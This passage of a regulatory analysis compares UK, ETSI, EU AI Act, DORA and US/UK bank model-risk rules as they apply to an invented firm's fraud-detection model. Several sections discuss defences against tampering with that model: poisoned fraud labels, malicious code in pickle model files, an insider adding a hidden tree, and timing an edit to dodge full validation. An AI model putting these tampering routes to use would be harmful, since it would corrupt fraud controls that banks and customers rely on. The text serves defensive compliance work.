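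The government took the code to ETSI, which published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. A guide, TR 104 128, followed in May. On 8 December, after a three-month approval procedure, ETSI adopted the requirements as a European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same title. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard.

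A European Standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. Under the AI Act, a firm that follows certain standards is legally presumed to comply, but only once the European Commission has listed those standards in the EU's Official Journal. EN 304 223 contains no claim to that status.

Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK would update its code to match the new standard. At the time, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, its method for assessing whether an organisation conforms to the standard. Until an assessor has applied such a method, a supplier's claim to follow EN 304 223 rests largely on the supplier's own judgement.

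### What the code and standard require of a fraud team

The main provisions on threat modelling, development environments and supply chains have the same wording in the UK code and EN 304 223.

Developers and operators "shall" analyse threats, but their threat modelling only "should" address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. These examples do not include model tampering or serialisation attacks, so a firm could claim to meet this provision with a threat model that omits its model files.

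Developers must create dedicated environments for development and model tuning. Technical controls must keep these environments separate and give each user only the access they need. Training data that isn't public may exist only in the training and development environments.

**Supply chains.** Both documents require "secure software supply chain processes" without specifying any. Developers must publish hashes for model components they share with others, so this requirement doesn't cover a model that the invented firm uses only internally. Firms must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. The invented firm should do this on the isolated machine it keeps for outside files.

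ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) repeats Sotiropoulos's fraud scenario almost word for word. Its entry on threat modelling still names the development environment and serialisation attacks. This is the clearest advice on the subject in any of the documents, but it is also among the easiest to ignore, because the guide only gives examples and allows readers to use other solutions.

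The guide also recommends that the fraud detection company scan third-party base models for serialisation attacks. That advice should also cover the company's own model files, since IBM's testers replaced model files in their clients' storage. The guide suggests fixing critical flaws in outside software within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days.

Under another entry, the company should ask its cloud suppliers for evidence that they follow TS 104 223. Requests like this can make a voluntary document legally binding. If a bank bought the invented firm's fraud service under a contract that required compliance with EN 304 223, the firm would have to comply or risk a claim for breach.

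### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main security duties only to high-risk systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. Point 5(b) of that annex covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". No other entry covers detecting ordinary payment fraud, so the invented firm's model is not high-risk as long as it does nothing else.

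The exception removes fraud detection from only one entry in the Act's list, point 5(b). If the Irish subsidiary used fraud scores to help decide which customers could borrow, the model would also be assessing credit, and the exception would probably not cover that use. The Act has a separate entry for certain law enforcement systems, so a police force could not rely on the exception in point 5(b) alone.

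The exemption in point 5(b) of the Act does not require that EU law provide for the fraud detection system. Recital 58, in the Act's introductory text, might suggest such a requirement because it exempts only systems "provided for by Union law" for detecting fraud in financial services, but a recital cannot override the operative text. A payment scorer would probably qualify on either reading, because EU payment rules require firms to monitor transactions for fraud.

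The Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk. Fraud models often profile customers' behaviour, but this rule does not cover an ordinary fraud model because it applies only to systems already listed in Annex III. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. A firm with a borderline use should record its reasoning and check it against the final guidelines.

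Article 15 does not apply to the invented firm, which falls outside the high-risk list. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" and, where appropriate, to have measures against poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. If these duties applied, they would cover the firm's labels and its downloaded base model. They would less clearly cover an insider's backdoor, because a data scientist with permission to edit the model is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

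An amending regulation, 2026/1744, changed the dates in 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it appeared on 24 July and would enter into force three days later. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it moved the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A fraud model that also assessed credit would therefore have to meet Article 15 from December 2027.

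### What DORA requires of the same systems

DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, payment institutions, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU. Its duties apply whether or not the AI Act classes a model as high-risk.

DORA's definitions cover software, hardware and any collection of information worth protecting. The invented firm's fraud labels, training code and model files all fit. The Irish subsidiary must:

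- keep an inventory of these assets and identify those that support critical functions
- restrict access to them
- record, test, approve and verify changes to its systems
- look for unusual activity
- keep backups separate from the original systems
- report major incidents to its supervisor.

If the UK parent trains the model on the subsidiary's behalf, DORA probably treats the parent as a technology supplier, even though both are in the same group. The subsidiary would need a contract that covers security, as it would with a cloud company. A free base model from a public website is different, because there is usually no continuing service and nobody to sign a contract with.

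Regulation 2024/1774 supplements DORA with more detailed rules. It requires most financial firms to separate production systems from development and testing, and to keep the people who approve a change independent of those who request or make it. Firms must also test open-source code, where feasible, before using it in production. Of these binding rules, this regulation comes closest to covering the invented firm's release process, but a firm might argue that the testing rule does not apply to a file of model parameters because it is not source code.

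Under the same regulation, systems outside production may hold customers' data only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form, except for approved, time-limited tests. This is a problem for fraud teams, which train their models on real payments. A firm could address it by treating its closed training environment as a production system, with production-level security.

DORA also requires most firms to test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors select some larger institutions, which must also undergo a simulated attack on their live production systems at least every three years. If the subsidiary's inventory listed the scoring service as critical but left out the training machines, the subsidiary could pass both kinds of test without anyone trying to break into those machines, where an attacker could alter the next model.

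### Model risk guidance for banks

From 2011, American banks mainly followed a supervisory letter called SR 11-7 on managing model risk. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work.

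The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers boosted trees and other traditional machine learning, but not generative AI or fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so a blocking threshold might fall outside the guidance.

SR 26-2 is advisory: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices.

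The one instruction in SR 11-7 directly relevant to tampering was that banks should control changes to a model's code so that it "cannot be altered except by approved parties", and log every change. The validation and governance sections of SR 26-2, which cover testing, monitoring, roles, inventories and documentation, have no equivalent. American banks must still protect model code under their separate information security duties, but a model risk team that works only from the new guidance may no longer see protecting that code as its job.

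In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024. It sets supervisory expectations and is not a statute. It applies to banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting model risk.

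Neither document applies directly to the invented firm, which is not a bank. They may still affect it through its customers, because SR 26-2 advises banks to validate models that they buy. The guidance accepts that a supplier may withhold code and data. A bank that could only send test payments and read the scores could not inspect the model file and would struggle to find a tree added to it.

### The rules side by side

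| Rule | Whom it binds | Training pipelines and model files | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code | Nobody by law | Separate environments, a secure supply chain, hashes for shared components | Published 31 January 2025 |
| TS 104 223 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | The same main requirements | Published April 2025 |
| TR 104 128 | Nobody | Examples, including threat modelling of development and scans of outside base models | Published May 2025 |
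| EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | The same main requirements as the UK code | Adopted 8 December 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, which excludes ordinary payment fraud models | Measures against poisoned data and pre-trained components | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| DORA | Most EU financial firms | General rules on access, changes, testing, backups and suppliers | Applied from 17 January 2025 |
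| SR 26-2 | Nobody; aimed at US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Validation and monitoring, with no specific rules on file security | Issued 17 April 2026 |
| SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations for UK banks with approved internal capital models | Validation, including checks that the model works as intended | Took effect 17 May 2024 |

### Would validation catch an altered model?

Bank validators look mainly for honest mistakes, such as unsuitable data, weak assumptions or an outdated model. They would probably notice an attack that made the model much worse overall, but would be far less likely to notice the extra tree from the earlier example.

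One common test, which SR 26-2 calls outcomes analysis, compares the model's scores with what later happened. It relies on the fraud labels, so it would miss frauds that nobody reports. SR 26-2 also mentions comparing the model with other models as an option where its theory is hard to assess. This comparison is more promising, especially with an independently trained model like the one suggested earlier.

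The timing of validation creates another gap. Validation generally happens before a model's first use, and the guidance lets each bank decide how often to check the model after that. If a bank retrained its model every month but validated it fully once a year, 11 of its 12 releases would go live without full validation. An insider who knew the schedule could tamper with one of those 11. SR 26-2 also allows for a model to be used before validation is complete if there is an urgent business need, with extra controls. A sudden wave of fraud could create that need when staff have little time to examine a new file.

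A validation covers only the copy of the model that the validators tested, so their report should include a hash of the complete set of model files.

Validation is a poor defence against code hidden in a pickle file, and loading the file could run that code on the validators' machine, which may hold models from across the bank. Someone has to check the file's format and signature before validation starts. SR 26-2 recommends independent experts who can challenge a model's developers, but a statistician may have no reason to look inside the file, so the validation team also needs a security specialist.

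Change control is better at stopping someone from overwriting an approved file, but much depends on what the firm counts as a change. DORA's change rules list software, hardware, systems and security settings, and an analyst who edited 13 fraud labels might not think any of these applied. The invented firm's change policy should therefore list edits to confirmed labels, new base models and new lookup tables as changes.
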